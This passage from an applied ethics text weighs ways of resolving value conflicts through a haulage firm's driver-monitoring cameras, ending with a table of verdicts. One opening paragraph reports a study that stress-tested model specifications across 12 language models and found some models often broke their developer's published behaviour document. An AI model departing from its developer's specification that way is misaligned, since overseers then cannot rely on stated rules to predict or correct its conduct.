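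Designers of general-purpose AI systems have the further problem that they cannot foresee every situation in which values will conflict. Some companies publish long documents about how their language models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and compared the answers of 12 models from four companies. The answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Some disagreement is to be expected because the companies have different policies. But OpenAI's models, which share one document, also broke it much more often in the cases where they disagreed. The researchers treated disagreement as a sign that a document contradicts itself or leaves something open. The haulage firm could similarly send difficult cases to all its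 depots and write more specific rules where the managers disagree.

Redesign is not always possible. Suppose the cameras are already running, and the manager learns that a driver is furious in a long tunnel with a full load of petrol. A phone call might calm him or distract him, and she has a minute to decide. Van den Hoven accepts that people cannot fully resolve such a situation once it has arisen. A small firm may also have to choose between finished products that the makers will not alter. In other cases, the aims are incompatible. If the drivers demand that no employer ever know how they feel, and the firm wants to identify those who need psychological help, no device can satisfy both.

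To live with such disagreements, Keulartz and colleagues suggest, among other things, thinking in degrees. In the Netherlands, conservationists and animal protectionists argued about whether cattle and horses released into nature reserves were wild or were domestic animals that people had to care for. Some philosophers proposed treating them as animals that gradually become wild, so that both sides' concerns would remain relevant. The firm and its drivers could likewise stop arguing about whether a cab is a workplace or a home, and agree on less monitoring when the driver is waiting and none when he is resting. Keulartz and colleagues admit that this does not always work. When people tried to settle disputes over embryos by calling them potential persons, the two sides still argued about whether embryos have any moral claims.

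Opponents can also set aside their basic disagreement and look for aims they share. Keulartz and colleagues mention American campaigners for and against abortion who found that both sides wanted to prevent unwanted pregnancies. The drivers and the firm could agree on realistic delivery times, even if they never agree on what an employer may know. If the manager still has to choose between two duties, Ross's advice about the broken promise applies, and she owes something to the people whose claim she did not meet.

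### The verdicts on the camera

The verdicts in the table are fairly similar, partly because they all rely on the same invented facts, including a warning device that works without reporting to anyone. If live alerts were the only way to prevent crashes, the verdicts would depend much more on the gaps in the last column.

| Method | Verdict | Reason | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's duties | Reject the plan unless it would prevent far more deaths than the alternatives | The firm promised privacy, and its own timetable adds to the danger | How many deaths would be enough |
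| Specified principles | Allow warnings to the driver, but no off-duty recording or reports of feelings | The firm can follow both narrower principles | Who chooses between rival specifications |
| Casuistry | Lock the recordings until a crash, and send no live alerts | The cockpit recorder is the most useful comparison | Which settled cases to compare |
| Just consequentialism | Exclude hidden and night-time filming, then choose the device, the timetable or both | Impartial people would reject the excluded policies | What to do about disputed policies, such as live alerts |
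| Wide reflective equilibrium | Warn tired drivers, but do not infer their feelings | This fits the manager's judgements, principles and evidence | Consistent beliefs may still be prejudiced |
| Redesign | Change the timetable and let only the driver hear warnings | Both values then need less sacrifice | What to do when it is too late or the aims exclude each other |
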